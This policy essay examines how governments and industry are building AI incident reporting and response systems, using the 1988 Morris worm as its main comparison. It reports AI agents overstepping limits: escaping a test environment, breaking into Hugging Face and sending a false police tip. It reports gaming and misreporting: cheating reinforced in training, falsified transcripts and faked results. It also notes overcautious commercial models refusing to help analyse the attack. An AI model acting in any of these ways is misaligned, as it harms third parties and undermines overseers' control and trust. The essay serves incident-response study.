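Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, on 4 October 2026. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), it will review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other failures, and recommend better ways to respond, including ways to use the government's existing powers. Its report is due within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027.

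The task force soon said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm, though no statute seems to support this requirement. At its first formal meeting, it asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to design the reporting process. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that on 17 October Clayton was still only considering a mandatory duty. He said he had told Anthropic to help the organisations its agents had affected and to patch their systems. This is a form of incident response in which the government presses the company to make the repairs.

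Clayton said the work builds on the White House accord of late September, in which large AI companies accepted voluntary safety principles. Trump called these principles "morally binding", which suggests they are not legally binding. A company that did not disclose an incident might embarrass the administration, but the accord alone would not give anyone a way to punish it.

By 12 November, Michael was reporting progress on national standards for developers' incident reports. UA.News' *Trump group discusses reporting AI-powered cyberattacks* says participants at the meeting also looked for ways to let banks, energy companies and emergency services report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The 2015 law that protects some such sharing was due to expire in December.

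Even if Congress creates a legal duty to report incidents, it may take a long time to have any effect. In 2022 Congress told CISA to require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. CISA sent its final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and it was still there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Companies had objected to the rule's scope, its cost and its overlap with other reporting duties. In the meantime CISA takes voluntary reports through its website. As the successor to US-CERT, it is also the federal body best placed to help if an AI agent breaks into a network, though it wasn't designed to work out why the agent did so.

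### Laws that wait for harm

California, New York and the European Union have made incident reporting compulsory for developers of the most powerful models. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit. Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

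*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that under both the Californian and the European definitions, these duties usually require a developer to report only after harm has occurred. In California, even the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts only if it results in harm such as death or injury. The one clear exception is a model that deceives its own developer to get round its controls. A developer may also be unable to see the harm, because it happens on someone else's systems weeks later.

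In the best-known incident of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI, reports that Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU, but European law does not require an independent investigation. GovAI observes that the public has learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and victims of the incidents, which suggests that the reporting laws have done little to make them public.

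A deadline would have helped in some of the year's cases but not in others. In June an OpenAI agent looking for information on health spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until mid-September. Any of the limits above would have shortened that delay, if the event had met the definition. In July a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Most of that delay came before Anthropic noticed, so a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that part.

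Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, announced a new AI safety regulator on 10 November. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, relaying Reuters, says Australia will make incident reporting compulsory. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, relaying The Guardian, says the government agreed to consider it. The Guardian's wording is probably closer to the recommendation the government accepted. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report, and admitted that for now they decided for themselves whether to report incidents.

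Most of these laws and plans also concentrate on a few large developers. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue for independent reporting that would also cover smaller and openly available models. They cite a June 2026 demonstration at the University of Toronto, which showed that such models could run a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If someone released a worm like that, there might be no large developer able to notice and report it.

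### An exchange run by industry

On 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, a group of companies published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The contributors included Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and Hugging Face, all members of the Open Secure AI Alliance. Under the plan, described in the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), members would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence. SAFE would notify affected organisations, look for recurring failures and publish advice, including tests and detection rules that other companies could reuse. No single vendor would control its findings.

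Under the draft, a member would have 72 hours to tell customers of a credible exposure of their data, four business days to report an incident to the exchange, and 30 days to publish a preliminary report, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Four business days is reasonable for studying causes but much too slow for coordinating a defence, since most of the important repairs for the Morris worm appeared within two days.

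SAFE offers no legal protection to a company that reports something damaging about itself. In Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), an Nvidia security executive said there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. That may be true of companies that mainly suffer such incidents or sell protection against them. A developer whose own agent caused the damage has more to lose, because a candid report would show what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this information would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher.

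### A regime with power to investigate

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a much stronger system, in which developers would write a "national security case" before releasing a powerful model to the public. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that the model poses no unacceptable risk to national security. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident.

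Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help a technically skilled person who is not a security expert to find and exploit flaws in a realistic setting. If such a person uses the model to do so, the developer has an incident, even if the person does no damage. The developer must notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the event. The agency can coordinate emergency containment. It then investigates, with extensive freedom to question the model, some access to its inner workings, and the relevant documents. It can then require every relevant developer, including those that had no incident, to improve their security.

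Ortega's definition avoids the main fault of the Californian and European ones because it doesn't require waiting for harm. But it depends on what the developer chose to claim. A vague case would contain fewer claims for events to weaken, so someone in government would have to read the cases critically before release. The regime also covers only models that the public can use, so as written it would probably have missed the July break-in, which involved a model OpenAI had not released. Ortega does note that developers could write similar cases for models they use internally.

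To justify these powers, Ortega compares AI with nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. Each could kill thousands of people quickly, and American law already requires incident reporting in those three fields, so Ortega sees their rules as promising templates. The risk of mass deaths is a good reason for a government to want strong powers, but it is weaker evidence that the same procedures would work for AI. An inspector who finds a cracked pipe in one reactor usually knows which other reactors have the same pipe, while investigators of an AI incident may not know which other systems share the flaw.

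### When to involve other countries

Gomez and colleagues address a narrower problem, which is how officials should decide that an incident needs international attention. They propose eight criteria, which an official works through in order:

1. Was AI a cause?
2. Do existing rules exclude the case, as they may for military systems?
3. Did the AI system help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? Any of these is enough for immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm.
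4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, officials assess them together.
5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require several countries?
7. Has one country suffered permanent damage that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The official then escalates the incident for international coordination, sends an alert to share information, or discards it. The third criterion follows the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox.

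They tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. Sudden, severe events were easy to assess, but large numbers of small harms were harder. One chatbot, for example, produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images of people per hour at its peak. A single image would not have reached the threshold, but the fourth criterion let the assessors count the images together. They admit that neither this case nor one about psychological harm met the scale's description of "severe" in any category. The result therefore depended partly on their judgement, and another official might not have escalated.

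The criteria guide a decision but do not establish anyone to make it. Such a decision could matter, for example, in the channel with China for AI incidents that the United States announced on 25 September 2026. If each government decides for itself what to mention, the channel could easily work but go unused.

### A national database

The Future Society, a non-profit, wants a federal database of AI incidents. Its director of US AI governance, Caroline Jeanmarie, suggested two tiers of reporting in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Reporting near misses and operational failures would be voluntary. The Center for Data Innovation, the Federation of American Scientists and a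 Stanford institute have also supported a national database.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that a sweeping reporting requirement would burden companies and might not produce useful information. He preferred to focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. He also warned that reports could lead to lawsuits, which would make the policy hard to pass. Jeanmarie replied that a company that reported incidents and learned from them would have evidence that it had acted reasonably. Both could be right, since the same report might show that a company responded carefully to an accident but had been careless beforehand.

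The two mostly agree on the mandatory tier, which is already limited to grave events. Most near misses would go to the voluntary tier, where a company's lawyers would have the most influence. Sean McGregor, who founded the independent AI Incident Database, gave a commercial reason for companies to take part anyway. Without good government statistics, he said, customers will blame even the most responsible company for the worst one's failures.

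### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to give the government more authority. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), one June bill would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities even if nothing had gone wrong.

The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. The bill would require companies to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order them to slow or shut down a system, and fine them up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others.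 Either limit might have kept the bill from applying to the incident OpenAI disclosed.

The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, is the proposal closest to NSDD-145. Developers would have to give the NSA access to powerful models before release, along with information about their training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with weapons. Release would generally depend on following the NSA's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

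In this respect the bill goes well beyond NSDD-145, which gave officials no power to compel private companies. But the bill has safeguards that the directive lacked. The Commerce Department would write the regulations, a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline, and Congress would debate the bill first. The bill provides for inspecting models before release and would do little for anyone dealing with an incident afterwards.

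Anthropic's draft bill is more like the settlement of 1987, which put a civilian department in charge. Developers would report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Only that department could try to stop a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the law would override some state rules on incident reporting. Anthropic would be subject to the law, so it has an obvious interest in a single regulator with a high burden of proof.

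The ROOT CAUSE Act would create an investigations board at CISA to find the causes of major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI, and recommend ways to prevent them. The board could not regulate anyone, and its findings would not make anyone liable, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

The table compares the main designs as of December 2026. The government schemes would use public money. A dash marks details that published accounts do not specify.

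| Scheme | Host and funding | Who reports | Duty or choice | Confidentiality | Power to act | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISIRT | SEI, with military sponsorship | Anyone who finds a flaw or attack | Choice | Uses CERT/CC's private channel | Advice and coordination | Announced 2023 |
| SAFE | Open Secure AI Alliance; funding – | Members | Choice to join, then deadlines | Confidential | Advice | Draft |
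| October 2026 practices | NIST, NSA and CISA | Developers | Choice | – | None | Published |
| Task force's process | Super Intelligence Force | Developers | Demanded; legal duty under consideration | – | Existing federal powers | In design |
| SB 53 | California's emergency office | Developers of the most powerful models | Duty | Exempt from public-records law | Fines | In force |
| RAISE Act | New York State | Large developers | Duty | – | Fines | Starts January 2027 |
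| EU AI Act | European Commission's AI Office | Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Duty | Officials must protect secrets | Demands for information, fines | In force |
| National database | Federal government | Companies | Duty for grave events, otherwise choice | – | – | Proposal |
| Ortega's regime | A federal agency | Developers of the most powerful models | Duty | – | Containment, investigation, orders to improve security | Proposal |
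| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Large developers | Duty | – | Shutdown orders, fines | In committee |
| American AI Security Act | Commerce and NSA | Developers, before release | Duty | – | Conditions on release | In committee |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce | Largest developers and their evaluators | Duty | – | Request to a judge | Private draft |
| ROOT CAUSE board | CISA | The board selects cases | – | – | Recommendations | Bill introduced |
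| Australian regulator | New national body | AI companies | Duty planned or under consideration | – | Large fines | Bill due 2027 |

### Aviation more often than CERT/CC

Of these schemes, only AISIRT is plainly presented as CERT/CC's successor. Most of the others have models in other fields. The Linux Foundation names NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as an example for SAFE, and supporters of a national database cite the government's tracking of aviation incidents and medical-device failures. Ortega draws on nuclear, aviation and biological regulators. The ROOT CAUSE board looks much like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but cannot regulate airlines.

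This is understandable, because aviation has the better record of learning from near misses. CERT/CC was set up to get repairs to many sites quickly, and its yearly incident counts were not very informative. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven dimensions on which such systems differ, including their policy goal and who submits reports. Most of the new designs differ from CERT/CC in their goal, because their designers want to find out what went wrong or to have the power to stop it.

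Still, SAFE has borrowed only part of the aviation model. NASA runs the reporting system because pilots might not confide in the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them. The FAA also generally waives penalties for accidental violations if the pilot reports promptly. SAFE's members would report incidents as pilots do, but no regulator has promised them anything in return.

SAFE would resemble CERT/CC day to day more than its designers acknowledge. It would take confidential reports, warn affected organisations and publish advice, with no power to make anyone follow it. CERT/CC earned cooperation on those terms, but it had a sponsor from the first day and staff who answered the telephone at night, while SAFE has only a draft, a list of contributors and a page for comments.

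## Does the precedent hold for AI incidents?

Writers who compare AI incidents with the 1980s tend to choose the Morris worm over *WarGames*. In March 2026, the security company Black Hills Information Security (2026) listed the worm and the founding of CERT/CC in training slides on AI incident response, to make the point that responders had faced new kinds of trouble before. The comparison became more prominent after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the NSA, called the break-in the most consequential hack since the worm, according to Nextgov's *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm* (2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier asked in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) how the break-in differed from the worm, which was "also an experiment that escaped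 the lab". He also asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the law that prosecutors had used against Morris.

The judgment on Morris's appeal partly answers the legal question, because his conviction depended on his intent to enter other people's machines. Nothing in OpenAI's published account suggests that its staff wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's machines.

### The argument from the worm

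The Foundation for American Innovation's essay *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (17 August 2026) applies the argument to AI policy most fully. It describes the worm as a "cheap" accident that showed Americans how weak their networks were before a hostile attacker could. They responded by creating CERT/CC, and other teams followed. The essay treats the Hugging Face intrusion as similarly lucky and argues that rapid-response communities for AI agents should start forming now.

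The premises of this argument are that a small shock makes people willing to act, that somebody can then set up a modest body almost at once, and that the body grows into a lasting system. *WarGames* would support it much less well than the Morris worm does, because officials spent most of the year after the film arguing about the NSA's authority.

Small shocks often lead to nothing, as Clifford Stoll found when he spent a year calling agencies about his intruder. AI has already had many small shocks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If each had created an opportunity to build an institution, there would have been dozens of opportunities by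 now. The Hugging Face intrusion attracted unusual attention, perhaps because it had an identifiable victim and hundreds of agents took part.

The premise about a quick start is better supported, though CERT/CC took about five weeks to appear, not the 72 hours claimed in later testimony noted by the Foundation for American Innovation. Even five weeks was possible only because DARPA had money and the Software Engineering Institute had people. AI has a comparable starting point, since the same institute has had an AI response team since 2023. A sponsor could expand that team without creating a new organisation, but the precedent doesn't guarantee that one will.

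William Scherlis told Communications of the ACM that the worm marked the point "when scale overtook trust". The response network did not grow automatically after that, as EuroCERT's failure showed. The think tank accepts that building a wider network took until 2005 and warns that AI will allow much less time. The warning is fair, but it weakens the argument from precedent, because CERT/CC's long and successful history is less reassuring if a response network for AI has to be useful within two or three years.

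### Repairing a model

The precedent is also weaker if AI failures differ from the software flaws that CERT/CC has handled for most of its history. In 1988 Keith Bostic at Berkeley wrote a fix for the mail program, and anyone with the source code could install it. A model's behaviour comes from training, so there may be no faulty line of code to replace.

A rival could learn from OpenAI's experience after the intrusion, for example, but would have to retrain its own models to benefit. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces part of the agents' behaviour to training that had reinforced increasingly elaborate cheating. The agents also rarely gave up, although the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. The company is now changing its training to reward models that stop safely or report that a task is broken. It paused one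 kind of training on models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

The best reply is that much of the repair did not involve retraining. When OpenAI tested the agents with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT, their tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The company produced these figures itself, in tests it ran with hindsight, but they suggest that developers can share useful safeguards long before anyone has corrected a model. The agents had also exploited ordinary flaws in another company's software, and patches for those can be copied as usual.

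A developer that runs a model on its own computers can also withdraw it from everyone at once, which Sun could not do with a faulty mail program in 1988. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model that had driven most of the attack. Nobody can withdraw a model this way once other people have copies of its weights.

### Reproducing a failure

Programmers at MIT could run the Morris worm on a test network and watch what it did, but an AI system may behave differently the next time somebody gives it the same task. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (9 January 2026) lists this low reproducibility as one reason investigators struggle to find root causes. Another is that a fault may involve the model, its data and several outside services at once.

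The guide also warns against fixed responses. If responders cannot tell which part of a changing system is causing the problem, they may shut down far more than they need to. The institute therefore asks organisations to improve both "observability" (how well people can see what a system is doing and why) and "controllability" (how precisely they can contain it), because an organisation that can stop a system but not observe it will tend to overreact, and one that can only observe it cannot intervene.

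Andrea Brennen of In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, recommends in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before anyone deploys it. Brennen notes that it can take weeks to understand why a system failed, so the plan sets out what to do with it while the investigation continues.

However, investigators do not always have to reproduce an event exactly. They can run a model many times and measure how often it does something similar, as OpenAI did after July. They can also study records of the original event. OpenAI gave outside investigators more than a thousand transcripts of its agents' actions and written reasoning. The agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. Still, the people fighting the worm had no written reasoning to consult,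 because the worm did not reason.

The Japanese institute doesn't think AI needs a separate system of incident response. It extends the usual stages of detection, containment and recovery, and points out that people will often detect an AI incident as an ordinary cybersecurity incident and discover the AI cause later. That favours adding AI specialists to existing teams, because whoever takes the first call may not know AI is involved.

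### Who has the evidence?

Every infected site had a copy of the worm to study, so separate groups could check each other's findings. After an AI incident, the victim has records of its own systems, but the developer usually has the model, its training data and the records of what the model was trying to do.

Two METR staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI for an outside investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote that they took no payment and thought the exercise set an excellent precedent. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the terms of their work, and they disclosed in the text any removal that was important to their conclusions. Their remit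 excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned repairs.

GovAI concluded that such voluntary investigations had produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered. A commenter on the copy posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board. METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models and analyse their training data.

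In 1988, people who understood the worm often did not know whom to call at other sites. But there are so few leading AI developers that an incident coordinator could list all their night-time phone numbers on one sheet of paper. The list would be less useful for openly available models, which anyone might be running.

### When the developer is also the reporter

Morris helped send an anonymous warning but had no control over the investigation, whereas OpenAI ran much of the investigation into its own agents and decided what to publish. Critics say this gives companies too much influence over how the public understands their failures, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*.

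In late May an OpenAI team noticed agents communicating in ways they should not have been able to and reaching the Internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant the team's discovery was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI admitted this embarrassing failure in its own report, so self-investigation did not prevent candour here, but outsiders can't tell what a less candid company would have left out.

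CERT/CC also depended on companies that were partly at fault, since it asked manufacturers to repair flaws they had shipped. But the manufacturers had usually not broken into anyone's computers, and customers or researchers could often demonstrate a flaw without their help. An AI developer can avoid this outside check if nobody else notices the incident.

In July, Hugging Face noticed the break-in and disclosed it before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Anthropic's accidental visa applications are a harder case, since the State Department apparently did not recognise them for what they were. Hoefer notes that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. Senator Ed Markey has proposed a stronger check, a five-member federal board that could subpoena evidence about major cyber incidents. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, the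 board would also publish its findings and run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. Companies could still report quietly, but they would no longer decide what investigators ask in the most serious cases.

### Incidents without an attacker

Brennen also presented a review of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021. In 95 per cent of them, all but eight or nine, there was no attacker. These included discrimination, mistakes by users, and models that deteriorated as the world changed. CERT/CC's advisories about intruders would have been of little use to the people harmed in these incidents.

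The review is a poor guide to the present balance, because it ends before ChatGPT and today's agents and covers only what the media reported. Newspapers may well prefer to report on a biased hiring program than on an obscure attack on a model's training data. But most of the troubling cases of 2026 also began without an attacker. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October by NIST, NSA and CISA, distinguishes cybersecurity incidents from control incidents by the system's role. A computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, while an AI system is the source of a control incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network. A control incident need not involve hacking, since an agent could move machinery or make a payment without authorisation.

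National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls this guidance the first government effort to help designers and users reduce the risks of AI agents. The Japanese institute had covered agents nine months earlier, so the guidance is probably the first only for the United States.

A response team has much of the same work to do whether or not there is an attacker. Morris did break into computers on purpose, but the overload that made the worm famous was a mistake. People had to stop the program, find out how it spread and warn others, and they would have done much the same if he had meant to cause the damage. A team also cannot wait to learn whether an event was deliberate, because it may take days to establish whether an AI agent was following an attacker's hidden instructions.

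### What happened at Hugging Face

During an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August account.

| Date | Event | Days since entry |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems and continue over the following days | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 5 |
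| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its responsibility | 10 |
| 5 August | OpenAI gives more detail at the Black Hat security conference | 25 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report; METR and Redwood publish theirs | 46 |

Four days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure of the breach and the discovery that the agents behind it were OpenAI's. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), from 20 July, describes an attack by an autonomous AI system with no known owner. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that the agents were its own almost by accident. It asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials that the agents had used, and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled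 them. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, although the Foundation for American Innovation writes that the truth emerged weeks later in a conference talk.

Of the two reports of 26 August, OpenAI's was 37 pages long and the outside investigators' was 91. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, which excludes the week when OpenAI discovered its own role.

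Companies and researchers divided up most of the work that CERT/CC normally does or coordinates.

| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Taking the victim's report | The FBI |
| Containing the agents | Hugging Face and OpenAI, each on its own systems |
| Analysing the intrusion | Hugging Face and OpenAI, with the security firm CrowdStrike checking OpenAI's findings |
| Analysing the agents' behaviour | OpenAI, and separately METR and Redwood |
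| Telling the maker of the flawed software | OpenAI |
| Notifying other affected services | OpenAI |
| Informing the public | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |

In the notice it published on 21 July and later updated, OpenAI (2026) did not mention any public body that coordinated the response. The response mostly worked. Hugging Face had detected the agents, stopped them on its systems and begun reconstructing events before OpenAI contacted it, and the two companies then worked together.

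A coordinator could still have helped in those four days. Between 13 and 19 July the agents were attacking OpenAI's internal networks, and on the 19th they gained full control of a research cluster. If on 16 July someone had phoned the few companies with agents capable of such an attack and asked them to check their records, OpenAI might have found the problem two or three days earlier and kept the agents out of that cluster. It might also have checked and missed the problem, given what it had overlooked since May.

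Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf also said at a conference in Helsinki that commercial models had refused to help analyse the attack because the material triggered their safety restrictions. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that the company tried several before turning to an open model that it could adapt and run itself. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller access. A response body could arrange such access for victims before they need it.

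### From July to December

DARPA had agreed to pay for a response team by the twelfth day after the worm's release. In the AI case, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act twelve days after the agents entered Hugging Face, and the industry's draft for a confidential incident exchange appeared on day 24. That pace compares quite well with 1988. But CERT/CC took its first call 34 days after the worm's release, and the new exchange still seems to have had nobody to take calls by early December.

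The government's responses came later and served other purposes. Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on day 85. As it started work, it told AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Justice Department added its own task force on 5 November. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it is meant to stop foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters from compromising American AI. Neither is a standing team that takes reports at any hour and coordinates repairs, and nobody seems to have set one up after the intrusion.

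OpenAI built the closest thing to an AI incident response team, but for its own use. Its monitoring now pages researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. In the most severe cases, they should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI has also clarified who must respond and who may stop or restart a run. These changes could well prevent a repeat at OpenAI, but they don't give the next victim anyone new to contact for help.

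The difference from 1988 is probably due partly to the lack of a single willing sponsor and partly to the kind of trouble each event caused. The worm left administrators at hundreds of sites needing the same repair and unable to find the people who had it, so a telephone number and a list of experts were obvious remedies. In July the main repairs concerned two companies and a software maker, which could talk to one another directly. People were most alarmed that OpenAI had missed the warning signs and then controlled much of the investigation, so it makes sense that they asked for reporting duties and independent investigators more than for another CERT/CC.

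### Before or after a shock?

Some people wanted a system for AI incidents long before July. An early version of Ortega's plan, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), appeared in March 2025 and already included its main powers. The case for building such a system early is that the field moves too fast to leave much time between a warning and a worse incident. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar capabilities soon. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that malicious attackers won't disclose their methods afterwards, so their victims will have to rely on whatever institutions already exist.

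The case for waiting is that people who design a body before an incident may give it the wrong powers. The same essay partly supports this view, since it expects failures to teach more than speculation about what agents might do. The July intrusion is better evidence. California's law did not require a report on it, and Ortega's regime would probably have missed it too. The guidance that agencies wrote afterwards, in October, applies directly to tests like the one that went wrong.

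This is an advantage of hindsight, but bodies designed after an incident tend to suit that kind of incident. CERT/CC's founders had just spent several days fighting a worm, and their approach was much less help when Slammer spread across the Internet in ten minutes. The next serious AI incident may involve a criminal using an open model, a case that the definition of a control incident leaves out.

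Waiting also had a drawback in this case. OpenAI could have recognized before the break-in that somebody should be able to stop a test when agents misbehave, and clearer rules in May might have prevented the incident. A list of contacts, a team on call at night, and an agreement on preserving evidence and sharing it with outsiders would have been useful in July for any kind of incident. The argument for waiting is much stronger for legal thresholds and powers of compulsion, which have to specify in advance what counts as an incident and who must obey.

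Even that part may come soon. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and more than half of voters in one exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that mandatory incident reporting could win support from large majorities in both parties. An ordinary bill would need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto would take 67 there and 290 in the House. Tam, in *United States*, noted that the federal proposals on incident reporting had still not become law in late November. House Democrats had also considered a single panel on AI, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions.
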